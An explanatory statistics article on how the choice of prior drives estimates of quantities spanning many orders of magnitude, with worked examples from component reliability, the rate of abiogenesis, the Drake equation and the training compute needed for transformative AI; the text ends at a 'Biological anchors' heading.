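# Prior sensitivity in estimates of quantities that span many orders of magnitude

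## What a prior does when a quantity could have almost any size

A prior is the probability distribution an analyst gives to an unknown quantity before taking a piece of evidence into account. Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the analyst swaps one defensible prior for another. In much of applied statistics the choice matters little, because the plausible values lie close together or the data are plentiful. It matters a great deal when the unknown could lie anywhere across ten or twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the evidence is thin. Examples include how often life starts on suitable planets, the amount of computation needed to train an AI system whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the number of people who will ever live. Researchers have published estimates of all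 of these, and to judge one, a reader has to know how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the prior.

### Bayes' rule on a small example

Suppose a manufacturer has a new electronic component and wants to know its average time to failure, x. The engineers are sure only that x is between 1 hour and 1,000,000 hours (about 114 years).

In a first, coarse version of the problem, x can only be 10, 1,000 or 100,000 hours. The engineers run one unit for 30 hours and it does not fail. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the probability that a unit runs for t hours without failing is e^(−t/x). For the 30-hour test, this is 5% if x is 10 hours, 97% if x is 1,000 hours and 99.97% if x is 100,000 hours. These figures are values of the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence as a function of the unknown quantity.

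Under Bayes' rule, the posterior, meaning the distribution after the evidence, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who founded the "objective" school of Bayesian statistics, stated the rule in nearly those words in his 1939 book, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008). An engineer who starts with a third on each candidate multiplies each third by that candidate's likelihood, rescales the results to sum to one, and ends with 2.5%, 48% and 49.5%. A colleague who has worked with similar parts might start with 10%, 80% and 10%, and would end with 0.6%, 88% and 11%.

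Both engineers now consider the 10-hour candidate very unlikely. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the evidence, favours 1,000 hours over 10 hours by about 19 to 1. The Bayes factor for 1,000 hours over 100,000 hours is 0.97, because a component of either kind would very probably survive a 30-hour test. The test therefore barely changes either engineer's odds between those two candidates.

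### The argument for a 1/x density

Over the full range from 1 to 1,000,000 hours, the prior has to be a curve, and the engineers need a reason to choose one curve over another. The simplest is the uniform prior, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. But 99.9% of the range lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours, so a uniform prior gives x only a 0.1% chance of being below 1,000 hours. This is a strong opinion about x, although the engineers said they had none.

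Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, offered a way to make "no opinion about the size" precise. Jaynes, a physicist, imagined two observers of the same process whose watches run at different rates. In the component example, let one engineer work in hours, with a prior density f(x), and another in some other unit, so that she records y = qx where he records x. For hours and days, q is 1/24. Call her density g(y). If the two are describing the same state of knowledge, they must give the same probability to the same physical range, so f(x)dx = g(y)dy, which means f(x) = q·g(qx). If in addition neither has any idea of the scale of the thing, then neither unit is special, both are in the same position, and they should use the same function: g = f. Hence

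f(x) = q·f(qx) for every positive q.

Setting x = 1 turns the equation into f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density must be a constant divided by the quantity. This is the scale-invariant prior, whose form stays the same when the unit changes.

A prior density proportional to 1/x gives the interval from a to b a weight proportional to ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the endpoints. The interval from 1 to 10 hours therefore has the same weight as the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours. On a finite range, this prior is called log-uniform because the logarithm of x is uniformly distributed, and every order of magnitude in the range has the same probability. For the component, the range from 1 to 1,000,000 hours covers six orders of magnitude. Three of them are below 1,000 hours, so the probability that x is below 1,000 hours is 50%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

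Jeffreys had reached the same density by a different argument. As Robert and colleagues recount, he noticed that some methods of measuring the charge of an electron yield the charge e and others yield e², and he wanted a rule that would give consistent answers for both. The 1/x density does, because the logarithm of a power of x is a multiple of the logarithm of x. They add that Lhoste had made the argument in 1923, and that it covers only powers. Many other transformations keep a quantity positive but do not preserve the 1/x form. Adding a constant is one example. Someone who puts a 1/x prior on the time to failure does not have a 1/y prior on y, the time to failure plus an hour of setting up.

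Jaynes argued that the 1/x prior suits only scale parameters, not every positive quantity. A scale parameter only stretches or shrinks the distribution of the data, as the average time to failure does. He also conceded that nobody is ever completely ignorant of scale. Changing from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, so the 1/x form holds only over the range that expresses the analyst's actual ignorance. The argument from units cannot determine where that range begins and ends.

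A probability has no unit, so the derivation does not apply when the unknown is itself a probability p. For that case Jaynes derived a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which J. B. S. Haldane had proposed in 1932. This density is uniform in the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and behaves like 1/p near zero. Robert and colleagues report that Jeffreys thought Haldane's prior too extreme and suggested 1/√(p(1−p)) instead, with little justification. Bayes and Laplace had used a uniform prior on p. Jaynes interpreted that prior as the state of knowledge of someone who began with Haldane's prior, then saw one success and one failure, and so knows that both can happen.

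### Ignorance of x, of log x and of 1/x

An engineer could describe the component equally well by its failure rate, 1/x, in failures per hour. If "no idea" justified a uniform prior on the time, it would seem to justify a uniform prior on the rate too. But the two priors are incompatible, because a uniform density in the rate corresponds to a density in the time proportional to 1/x², which is concentrated at short times. The table gives the results for x between 1 and 1,000,000 hours, before the test and after 30 hours without a failure.

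| Prior is uniform in | Density in x | Chance that x < 1,000 | Median of x | Mean of x | Chance that x < 1,000 after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time, x | constant | 0.1% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| order of magnitude, log x | 1/x | 50% | 1,000 | 72,000 | 30% |
| rate, 1/x | 1/x² | 99.9% | 2 | 14 | 97% |

The test changes the log-uniform estimate appreciably but barely changes the other two. Enough data would make all three converge, but 30 hours on one unit is far too little.

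The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this problem with a smaller example, adapted from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if one spreads the probability evenly over side length, 1/4 if over face area, and 1/8 if over volume. All three answers rest on the principle of giving equal probability to cases one cannot tell apart, which critics conclude extracts information from ignorance. Some of them would rather assign a range of probabilities, or none.

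The answers for the cube differ by at most a factor of four, while those for the component differ far more because its range is much wider. If x lies between 1 and R, the chance that it falls below √R is 1/(√R + 1) under the prior uniform in x, one half under the log-uniform prior, and √R/(√R + 1) under the prior uniform in 1/x. For R = 4, these chances are 33%, 50% and 67%, a disagreement most people could accept. For R = 1,000,000, they are 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%, as in the table. For a quantity that might span twenty orders of magnitude, the chance under the prior uniform in x drops to one in ten billion.

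People make this substitution without noticing. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, examined an analysis by Lineweaver and Davis, who had put a uniform prior on the chance that life arises on an Earth-like planet within a fixed interval of time. Brewer showed that this is equivalent to a prior on the expected waiting time for life with approximately a 1/x² density, starting at the length of the interval. Brewer also pointed out that the prior looks odd in its original form, because it makes a chance between 0.49 and 0.51 exactly as probable as a chance between 0 and 0.02, and gives almost no weight to values such as one in a million.

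Jeffreys proposed a formal rule for choosing a prior in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the planned experiment can be expected to distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown. The rule gives equivalent priors under any smooth relabelling, so the analyst can start from either the time or the rate. However, the prior depends on the planned experiment, even when the component is the same. If the engineers plan to run a unit until it fails, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/x and a 50% chance that x is below 1,000 hours. If they instead plan to run the test for 30 hours and count the failures, replacing the unit each time, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/√r for the failure rate r. The corresponding density for the time is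 proportional to x^(−3/2), and the chance that x is below 1,000 hours becomes 97%.

Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe how Jeffreys moved from his 1931 view that logic singles out one prior towards treating priors as conventions that an international body could set, as it might set units of measurement. They think his rules are reasonable for large samples, but warn that for small ones "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution". That warning applies especially strongly when only one or two observations are available to estimate a quantity that could lie anywhere within twenty orders of magnitude.

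Without end points, the 1/x density is an improper prior, which is a weighting over possible values whose total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Analysts still use such priors because the ratio of any two weights is meaningful and because multiplying the prior by the likelihood often produces a posterior with a finite total, as lecture notes from Duke University explain, though whether this makes them legitimate is disputed.

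### Lognormal and Pareto distributions

The log-uniform prior has hard edges, so x may be 999,999 hours but not 1,000,001. Forecasters often prefer a curve that tails off, such as the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is s, the mean is m·e^(s²/2). Because s is squared in the exponent, a modest widening of the curve can multiply the mean many times over.

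A Pareto distribution has a lowest value, x_min, and above it the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^a.

The larger a is, the faster the tail thins out. When a = 1, a value ten times larger is ten times less likely to be exceeded, and when a = 2, it is a hundred times less likely. Both the lognormal and the Pareto are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so rare values can account for most of the average.

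The mean of a Pareto distribution can be infinite. With each order of magnitude, the values grow by a factor of 10 and their probability shrinks by a factor of 10^a, so each order of magnitude contributes 10^(1−a) times as much to the mean as the one below it. If a is greater than 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean, a·x_min/(a − 1). If a is exactly 1 they are all equal, and if a is less than 1 they grow, so in both cases the mean is infinite. The prior that is uniform in the failure rate is a Pareto distribution with a = 1, and its mean is finite only because it is cut off at 1,000,000 hours. Each of its six orders of magnitude adds 2.3 hours to the mean, which gives the 14 hours in the table.

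When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any finite sample is still finite, but it can vary enormously from one sample to the next and is no guide to what another sample would yield. Newman (2005) explains this in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, where the fits to the sizes of solar flares and of wars correspond to a tail index a of about 0.8. It is harder to establish whether a real process has such a tail. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) lists losses for which infinite-mean models fit better than finite-mean ones, and notes that one can never be sure such a model generated the data.

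Four engineers could all give 1,000 hours as the median for the component and still have very different means. The first uses a lognormal prior with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and her mean is 14,000 hours. The second uses the log-uniform prior, and the mean is 72,000. The third uses a lognormal prior wide enough to leave 5% below 1 hour and 5% above 1,000,000, and his mean is 6.8 million hours, well outside the range that seemed certain at the start. The fourth uses a Pareto prior starting at 1 hour, which needs a shape parameter a of about 0.1 to have that median and so has no finite mean. All four would give the same answer if asked whether the component will more likely than not average over 1,000 hours.

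### Shape, end points and the number reported

Anyone who puts a prior on a quantity that could have almost any size chooses the prior's shape, where it begins and ends, and whether to report a median, a mean or a probability. People often make these choices without stating them.

The table shows the effect of the prior's shape, but its end points get less attention, perhaps because they seem like a minor detail. If the engineers keep the log-uniform prior but raise the upper limit to a billion hours, the chance that x is below 1,000 hours falls from 50% to 33%, the median rises from 1,000 to 32,000, and the mean rises from 72,000 to 48 million. If they instead extend the range downwards by the same factor, to a thousandth of an hour, the chance rises to 67% and the median falls to 32 hours, while the mean falls only to 48,000. The median is equally sensitive to both ends, but the mean depends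 almost entirely on the upper one. The 30-hour test does not remove this sensitivity. After the test, the chance that x is below 1,000 is 30% with an upper limit of a million hours and 18% with a limit of a billion. It keeps falling towards zero as the limit rises, because surviving 30 hours is consistent with any larger value of x.

The log-uniform prior on the original range has a median of 1,000 hours and a mean of 72,000, and both are correct. The mean is large because the top order of magnitude, with a sixth of the probability, supplies 90% of it, and x has an 81% chance of being below its mean. A buyer who wants to know how long a typical component will last needs the median, while one adding up hours of service over many independent designs needs the mean. Even the mean is ambiguous, because an engineer can average either times or failure rates. Averaged over the same prior, the failure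 rate is 0.072 per hour, or one failure every 14 hours, so two engineers with identical beliefs can report figures that differ by a factor of about 5,000.

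## How often life arises: one observation under several priors

Nobody has found life anywhere but on Earth, and here it began early. Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago with a molten surface. The oldest undisputed microfossils date from about 3.5 billion years ago, and more doubtful chemical traces go back 4.1 billion years. This early start can be read as evidence that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is easy, because an improbable event would not usually happen so soon. The strength of that evidence depends on the prior for the rate of abiogenesis, which could lie anywhere across twenty or more orders of magnitude.

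### An early win in a lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is...*, turned the argument into a calculation and explained it with a lottery. Every gambler in a group has the same unknown chance q of winning on any one day. Only gamblers who have won at least once within 12 days count, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has already "won". One of these winners, picked at random, turns out to have won within the first 3 days. The probability of that is

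[1 − (1 − q)³] / [1 − (1 − q)¹²].

It rises with q, and Lineweaver and Davis conclude with 95% confidence that q is above 0.12. For the Earth, they assume that life appeared within 600 million years of the last impact violent enough to sterilise the planet. Their main result, from the same reasoning, is that the probability that life has arisen on Earth-like planets older than about a billion years is above 13%, again with 95% confidence.

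The formula equals 1 when q is 1 and falls only to 1/4 as q approaches zero. If a gambler wins just once in 12 days, against enormous odds, there is still a one in four chance that the win came in the first three days. So the early win can favour a large q over a tiny one by a factor of 4 at most, which is weak evidence for excluding any value of q at 95% confidence.

The rest came from the uniform prior that Brewer identified in their analysis. That prior gave q only a 12% chance of being below 0.12, and the early win cut this to 5%. Under a log-uniform prior from one in a million to 1, the chance falls from 85% to 67%. If the range starts at one in a trillion, it falls from 92% to 81%.

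Brewer contrasted the uniform prior with Haldane's, which is uniform in the log-odds. Someone who holds Haldane's prior expects life to arise on almost all suitable planets or almost none. The prior's total weight is infinite near probabilities of both 0 and 1, so Brewer suggested trimming it.

For the analysis itself, Brewer switched to the expected waiting time for life, with a 1/x prior. The likelihood peaks at about 250 million years, the time Brewer assumed life actually took to arise, but levels off well above zero beyond about 2 billion years. If life is so improbable that the Earth was lucky to get it once, its origin was equally likely to fall at any time up to now, so expected waiting times of 10 billion and 10³⁰ years give the same prediction. With Brewer's figures, the likelihood at the peak is only about 6 times its value for an infinite waiting time. Because the likelihood stays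 above zero, the posterior has an infinite total without an upper limit on the waiting time, and Brewer could give no credible interval.

### A constant rate and three priors

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) present the full calculation and state their prior explicitly. They estimate λ, the rate at which life arises on a lifeless Earth-like planet, in events per billion years. They assume that λ is zero until the planet becomes habitable and constant afterwards, and they do not model the chemistry. The probability that life has appeared after a habitable time t is then 1 − e^(−λt).

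The Earth's history supplies two times. The first, Δt₁, runs from the moment the planet became habitable to the earliest evidence of life. The second, Δt₂, runs from the same moment to the latest date at which life could have started and still have produced someone to ask about it by now. If evolution needs at least a billion years to get from microbes to astronomers, a planet where life began half a billion years ago has no astronomers yet. People were bound to find themselves on a planet where life began within Δt₂, so the likelihood is the fraction of such planets on which it began within Δt₁:

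(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)).

This is 1 for a very high rate and Δt₁/Δt₂ for a very low one, however low, so the evidence can favour a high rate over a minute one by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁. In Spiegel and Turner's "optimistic" case, life appears within 200 million of an available 3 billion years, which gives a factor of 15. In a "conservative" case, life takes up to 800 million years to appear and evolution needs 3.1 billion more, which gives 1.1. They reached a factor of 300 only by supposing that life appeared within 10 million years, for which they knew of no direct evidence.

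How long evolution takes matters a good deal here. In a 2002 *Comment* on Lineweaver and Davis, Flambaum argued that we should expect life to start early if the path from the first cell to humans includes many crucial steps. All the steps have to fit into the time available, so life has to start early whether or not it starts easily. Flambaum took the timing of life on Earth as a sign of about ten such steps, and thought it was hardly any evidence about life elsewhere.

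Spiegel and Turner tried priors uniform in the rate λ, in its logarithm and in its inverse, the mean waiting time. They set the upper limit at 1,000 events per billion years and tried three lower limits, which correspond roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once per galaxy and once in the observable universe. With the logarithmic prior and the highest lower limit, they report about a 12% chance that λ is below 1 in the optimistic case. Integrating their formula directly gives 9%, and the table below uses this method throughout.

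| Prior uniform in | Lower limit of λ (per billion years) | Chance that λ < 1, before | Chance that λ < 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| logarithm of the rate | 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| logarithm of the rate | 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| logarithm of the rate | 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| inverse of the rate | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The priors uniform in the rate and in its inverse lead to opposite conclusions, and both conclusions are already present in the priors before any geological evidence is considered. Lineweaver and Davis's uniform prior on a probability behaves like the prior uniform in the rate when the rate is small. Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior, the only one of the three that the evidence changes much, but its results depend on the lower limit chosen for the rate λ. With a lower limit of 10⁻²², there is a 32% chance that λ is below 10⁻³, in which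 case at most about one Earth-like planet in a hundred would develop life in 10 billion years. The chance that λ is below 1 reaches one half when the lower limit is about 10⁻³⁶, and it keeps rising as the limit falls. In the conservative case, with a lower limit of 10⁻³, the evidence only reduces the chance that λ is below 1 from 50% to 47%, even under this prior.

A second, independent origin of life would change this. Observers must find themselves on a planet with life, but its neighbours need not have life, so a discovery on Mars would need no correction for selection. The likelihood of a second origin, 1 − e^(−λt), goes to zero as the rate λ does. Spiegel and Turner considered a case where life arose on Mars within half a billion years and Mars shares the Earth's λ. In their optimistic case, the probability that λ is below 1 falls to about 1% for all three lower limits, because the data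 themselves now exclude very low rates.

*On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (Chen and Kipping, 2018) compares other kinds of evidence that might be found. Even older fossils could only raise the lower bound on the rate. A survey of Earth-like planets around other stars that found life on some and not on others would set both a lower and an upper bound.

### Fast life against slow life

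David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to avoid the need for a prior in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). He agrees that a log-uniform prior cannot resolve the question, because the posterior depends on the end points chosen for the prior. He instead compares two extreme hypotheses, one in which life typically arises very quickly compared with the time it took to leave a trace, and one in which it typically takes far longer. The likelihood approaches a fixed value at each extreme, so the Bayes factor between them can be calculated without a prior on the rate.

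Kipping also dropped the assumption about how long evolution takes and treated intelligence as a second random process, which starts once life exists. Both processes have to finish within the Earth's habitable window T, about 5.3 billion years. Let t be the time from the start of the window to the first trace of life. If both processes are slow but both finished in time, every pair of durations that fits into the window is equally probable, and the fraction of pairs that agrees with the Earth's record is 2t²/T². If life arises quickly and only intelligence is slow, the fraction is t/T. The second fraction is T/(2t) times the first. This factor would be larger if intelligence evolved faster, so T/(2t) is a minimum.

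If the earliest evidence of life is the microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago, t is 0.94 billion years and the Bayes factor in favor of life arising quickly is at least 2.8. If it is the disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago, the Bayes factor is 8.7. A Bayes factor of 10 is a common threshold for strong evidence.

The evidence has since passed that threshold. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a 2024 genetic study that dated the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all present life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. This makes t about 0.2 billion years and the factor 13, with a 68% interval from 9.9 to 18.4. The central value stays above 10 under any assumption about how long the Earth will remain habitable, and it would still be 10.0 if an unknown civilisation had already existed in the Cambrian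 period, 535 million years ago. Kipping cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny and that planets like the early Earth may be very rare.

Given a Bayes factor of 13, anyone who thought fast and slow abiogenesis equally probable should now be about 93% confident that it is fast, and considerably more confident than in 2020. But a Bayes factor only multiplies the prior odds. A log-uniform prior from 10⁻²² to 1,000 events per billion years has about 22 orders of magnitude on the slow side and 3 on the fast side, so the same factor turns odds of 3 to 22 into 39 to 22, or a 64% probability that abiogenesis is fast. If the range goes down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability is 28%. The factor also does not distinguish between slow rates, such as one at which life would take 50 billion years to arise and one at which it would take 10⁵⁰ years.

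Kipping also proposes a prior, Jeffreys's 1/√(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of reruns of the Earth's history in which life would appear. It needs no arbitrary end points and favours neither high nor low values of f. However, it gives a probability of only 0.06% to f being less than one in a million, which is a strong assumption for someone who has no idea of f's order of magnitude.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as the evidence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, noticed that Brewer's likelihood and Kipping's differ because Brewer takes the present date as given and Kipping treats it as data. Both likelihoods are correct on those terms. They add a third factor for the fact that anybody exists, which rules out only rates so low that life would probably have arisen on none of the habitable planets. The resulting lower limit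 on the rate depends on how many habitable planets there are, including any beyond the observable universe. They conclude that life's early start still does not rule out the pessimistic values.

The rule for conditioning on one's own existence can matter as much as the prior. The statistician Radford Neal proposed conditioning on the fact that someone with exactly one's own memories exists somewhere. The more planets have life, the more probable it is that such a person exists, so the likelihood is proportional to the chance of life per planet. This cancels the 1/x in a log-uniform prior. Brewer and colleagues calculate that a person who knew only that she existed would then be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They regard this as a reason to reject the rule.

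### Multiplying uncertain factors

The rate of abiogenesis is also one of the seven factors that the radio astronomer Frank Drake multiplied together in the 1960s to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Many people have filled in a best guess for each factor and obtained a large N, yet nobody has detected another civilisation. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using a best guess for each factor creates the paradox.

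"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

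The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The median is closer to the geometric mean, which is lower because on a logarithmic scale a factor between 0 and 0.2 can fall far below 0.1 but can rise only to twice that. Each factor has a geometric mean of 0.074, so its ordinary mean is 1.36 times larger, and over nine factors this ratio compounds to about 16. The median number of civilisations is about 9, and a quarter of the draws have an expected number below 1. With wider ranges or more factors, the mean and the median move further apart, and a few galaxies with very many civilisations keep the mean high.

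For the actual equation, Sandberg and colleagues used these ranges:

| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| habitable planets per such star | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| fraction of habitable planets with life | 1 − e^(−r), with r lognormal, median 1, standard deviation 50 orders of magnitude |
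| fraction of those with intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| fraction of those that are detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| years for which they stay detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

Here r is the expected number of origins of life per habitable planet. The mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that N is below 1, taken as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, is 52%, and the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is 38%. Reshuffling the point estimates that earlier writers had published for each factor gives 30% and 10% for these two chances.

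The mean of N can be 27 million even when there is an even chance that N is zero, because the mean depends only on the average of each factor's distribution. The average fraction of habitable planets with life is one half. It would be one half if exactly half of them had life, or if there were an even chance that nearly all or nearly none did. The mean of N is the same in both cases, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about one in eight in the first and one in two in the second. The lifetime of civilisations further widens the gap between the mean of N and its typical value. The median lifetime is a million years, but the mean is over 500 million, nearly all of it from the top order of magnitude.

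### What the range for abiogenesis does to the answer

Sandberg and colleagues defend their 50 orders of magnitude by splitting r into factors. The time available for abiogenesis is uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude, and the volume of suitable material by 20 or more. The rate per unit of volume could vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, because the time a random search takes to find a working molecule grows exponentially with the molecule's size. Critics can reply that early chemistry was presumably not a random search, and that catalysts nobody has yet identified could have sped it up enormously. The method is also lopsided, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0. Extra uncertainty therefore mostly lengthens the lower tail, even when it concerns additional ways life might start.

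The next table shows the effect of this one choice by changing only the fraction of habitable planets with life and leaving the other six factors unchanged.

| Fraction of habitable planets with life | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 20% | 0% |
| log-uniform, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 82% | 33% |
| as in Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |

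Every choice of prior leaves some chance of an empty galaxy, so that part of the paper's conclusion is solid. An empty observable universe is possible only if the prior allows life to be extremely rare. The 52% also depends heavily on where the lognormal is centred. With so wide a spread, r is nearly always either far above 1, so that every habitable planet has life, or far below 1, so that practically none does. The two cases are roughly equally likely because the median of r is 1. Sandberg and colleagues chose that median as a generous one that made their own case harder, and they point out that raising it by ten orders of magnitude changes little. This is true only because the standard deviation is five times that shift.

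Lumina, a company that sells modelling software, rebuilt the model and got 48% instead of 52%, with a median N of 1.8 instead of 0.32, and could not find out why. It seems to have entered the standard deviation of 50 in natural-log units, which makes it about 22 orders of magnitude instead of 50. Recalculating with 22 gives Lumina's two figures, and with 50 gives the published ones. An error of 28 orders of magnitude in the model's most important input therefore changes the headline probability by only four points. Lumina thought even its narrower range was implausibly large. When it used milder assumptions, such as a fixed 16% of habitable planets with life, the chance of an empty galaxy fell to between 17% and 23%. Sandberg and colleagues describe a second version of the model in a supplement, which builds r up from its separate components and gave 84%.

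Sandberg and colleagues also update on the failure to detect other civilisations. Finding no signals from a thousand nearby stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to 53%. Observing that no civilisation has ever spread through the galaxy and settled here raises it to 99.6%. Each update mainly changes the fraction of planets with life, which has the widest prior. Its median drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of civilisations at most roughly halves. They infer that the lack of detections is a poor reason to expect humanity's early extinction, but say this would change if the uncertainty about the earlier steps were less than about 7 orders of magnitude.

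### A prior on the logarithm of the logarithm

The physicist Max Tegmark had gone further, using a log-uniform prior with no stated lower limit. The observable universe has about 10²¹ rocky planets, so humanity probably has company if the chance P of intelligence arising on a planet is above 10⁻²¹, and is probably alone otherwise. If P can range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, a log-uniform prior puts 21% of the probability above 10⁻²¹. That share approaches zero as the lower limit falls, and Tegmark concluded that we are probably alone.

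Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objected that a prior with an undefined lower limit cannot support a conclusion. The observable universe has a finite number of possible configurations, which suggests a lower limit of about 10 to the power of −10¹²². With that limit, a log-uniform prior assigns so much probability to our being alone that hardly any evidence could change the conclusion.

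Lacki's remedy is to spread the probability evenly over ln(1 − ln P). If intelligence needs some number of independent conditions, each with a similar chance of being met, then ln P is proportional to the number of conditions. Someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of that number should therefore use a prior that is log-uniform in the magnitude of ln P. This prior gives about as much probability to values of P between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as to values between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

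Lacki took the lower limit from the number of possible genome sequences and found an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. A limit of about 10 to the power of −10⁹ reproduces that figure, while a log-uniform prior over the same range would give a chance of about two in a hundred million. Lowering the limit to the one from physics reduces Lacki's 18% to 1.4%. Other assumptions, including how many times intelligence can arise on one planet, raise the 18% to as much as 47%.

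## How much computation transformative AI requires

The largest AI training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. That year, forecasters began serious attempts to estimate how many it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody had ever trained such a system, so forecasters had even less data than researchers have on the origin of life. But they could at least argue for both a lower and an upper limit, whereas the rate of abiogenesis has no obvious lower limit.

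### A bound at each end

The lower bound is 10²³ operations, because if that were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative system by 2020. The upper bound is 10⁴³ operations, a rough estimate of what it would take to rerun the evolution of animal brains by brute force. Evolution produced human intelligence once, so a search on that scale ought to be able to do it again.

The bounds are 20 orders of magnitude apart. A log-uniform prior gives each order a probability of 5%, so the median is 10³³ and the first four orders have a combined probability of 20%. If runs of 10²⁵ operations also fail, the first two orders are ruled out, the probability is spread evenly over the remaining 18, and the next four have a combined probability of 4/18, or 22%. The table repeats this calculation for other priors. The bell curve is a normal distribution over the exponent, centred on 33, with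 95% of its probability between the bounds and the rest cut off.

| Prior | 10²³ to 10²⁷ | Median | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹, once 10²⁵ has failed | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-uniform, up to 10⁴³ | 20% | 10³³ | 22% | 10³⁴ |
| log-uniform, up to 10⁶³ | 10% | 10⁴³ | 11% | 10⁴⁴ |
| bell curve in the exponent | 10% | 10³³ | 17% | 2 × 10³³ |
| uniform in operations | 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁴² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁴² |
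| uniform in 1/operations | 99.99% | 2 × 10²³ | 99.99% | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Hardly anyone would defend the last two rows. The first three are all reasonable, and the probabilities they give for the next four orders of magnitude differ by a factor of two, a small difference compared with those for the origin of life. Failure so far raises the probability in each of these three rows, because it rules out only values at the low end.

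### Whether the upper bound is informative

Defenders of the log-uniform rule offer it as a first guess for someone who knows only the two bounds. They point to the history of algorithms, where the first sign that a problem can be solved is often the discovery of a very slow method, and later improvements routinely reduce the operations needed by as much as from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰. If 10⁴³ operations are enough and 10²³ are too few, the rule gives a 50% chance that 10³³ are enough.

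The objection is that the bound applies to brute-force evolution, while the question is about neural networks. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster without fundamentally changing it, but a speedup of ten billion times nearly always comes from a different kind of algorithm, and the computation the old one needed is no guide to how much the new one will need. Neural networks might stop improving well short of transformative AI however much computation they get, and the amount that brute-force evolution would take has no bearing on whether they will. The objector also asks whether anybody's forecast would change if rerunning evolution had turned out to take 10⁶⁰ operations.

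Under the log-uniform rule, raising the upper limit would cut the probability of the next four orders of magnitude above 10²³ from 20% to 11% and raise the median to about 3 × 10⁴¹. It is harder to say whether the forecast should change this way. If the objector is right, the range has no upper limit, and the log-uniform prior gives no definite probability to any four orders of magnitude, just as it gave none for abiogenesis without a lower limit. The forecaster then needs some other reason to expect the answer to be near 10²³ or far above it, such as a view of how neural networks improve with size.

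Defenders accept one limit to their rule. If the bounds were 2 to the power 2¹⁰ and 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, they would put the median near 2 to the power 2⁵⁰. This means spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent, as Lacki did for extraterrestrial intelligence. Doing the same for computation makes little difference, because the upper bound's exponent (43) is less than twice the lower bound's (23). The median falls from 10³³ to about 3 × 10³¹, and the probability in the first four orders of magnitude rises from 20% to 26%.

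### Biological anchors

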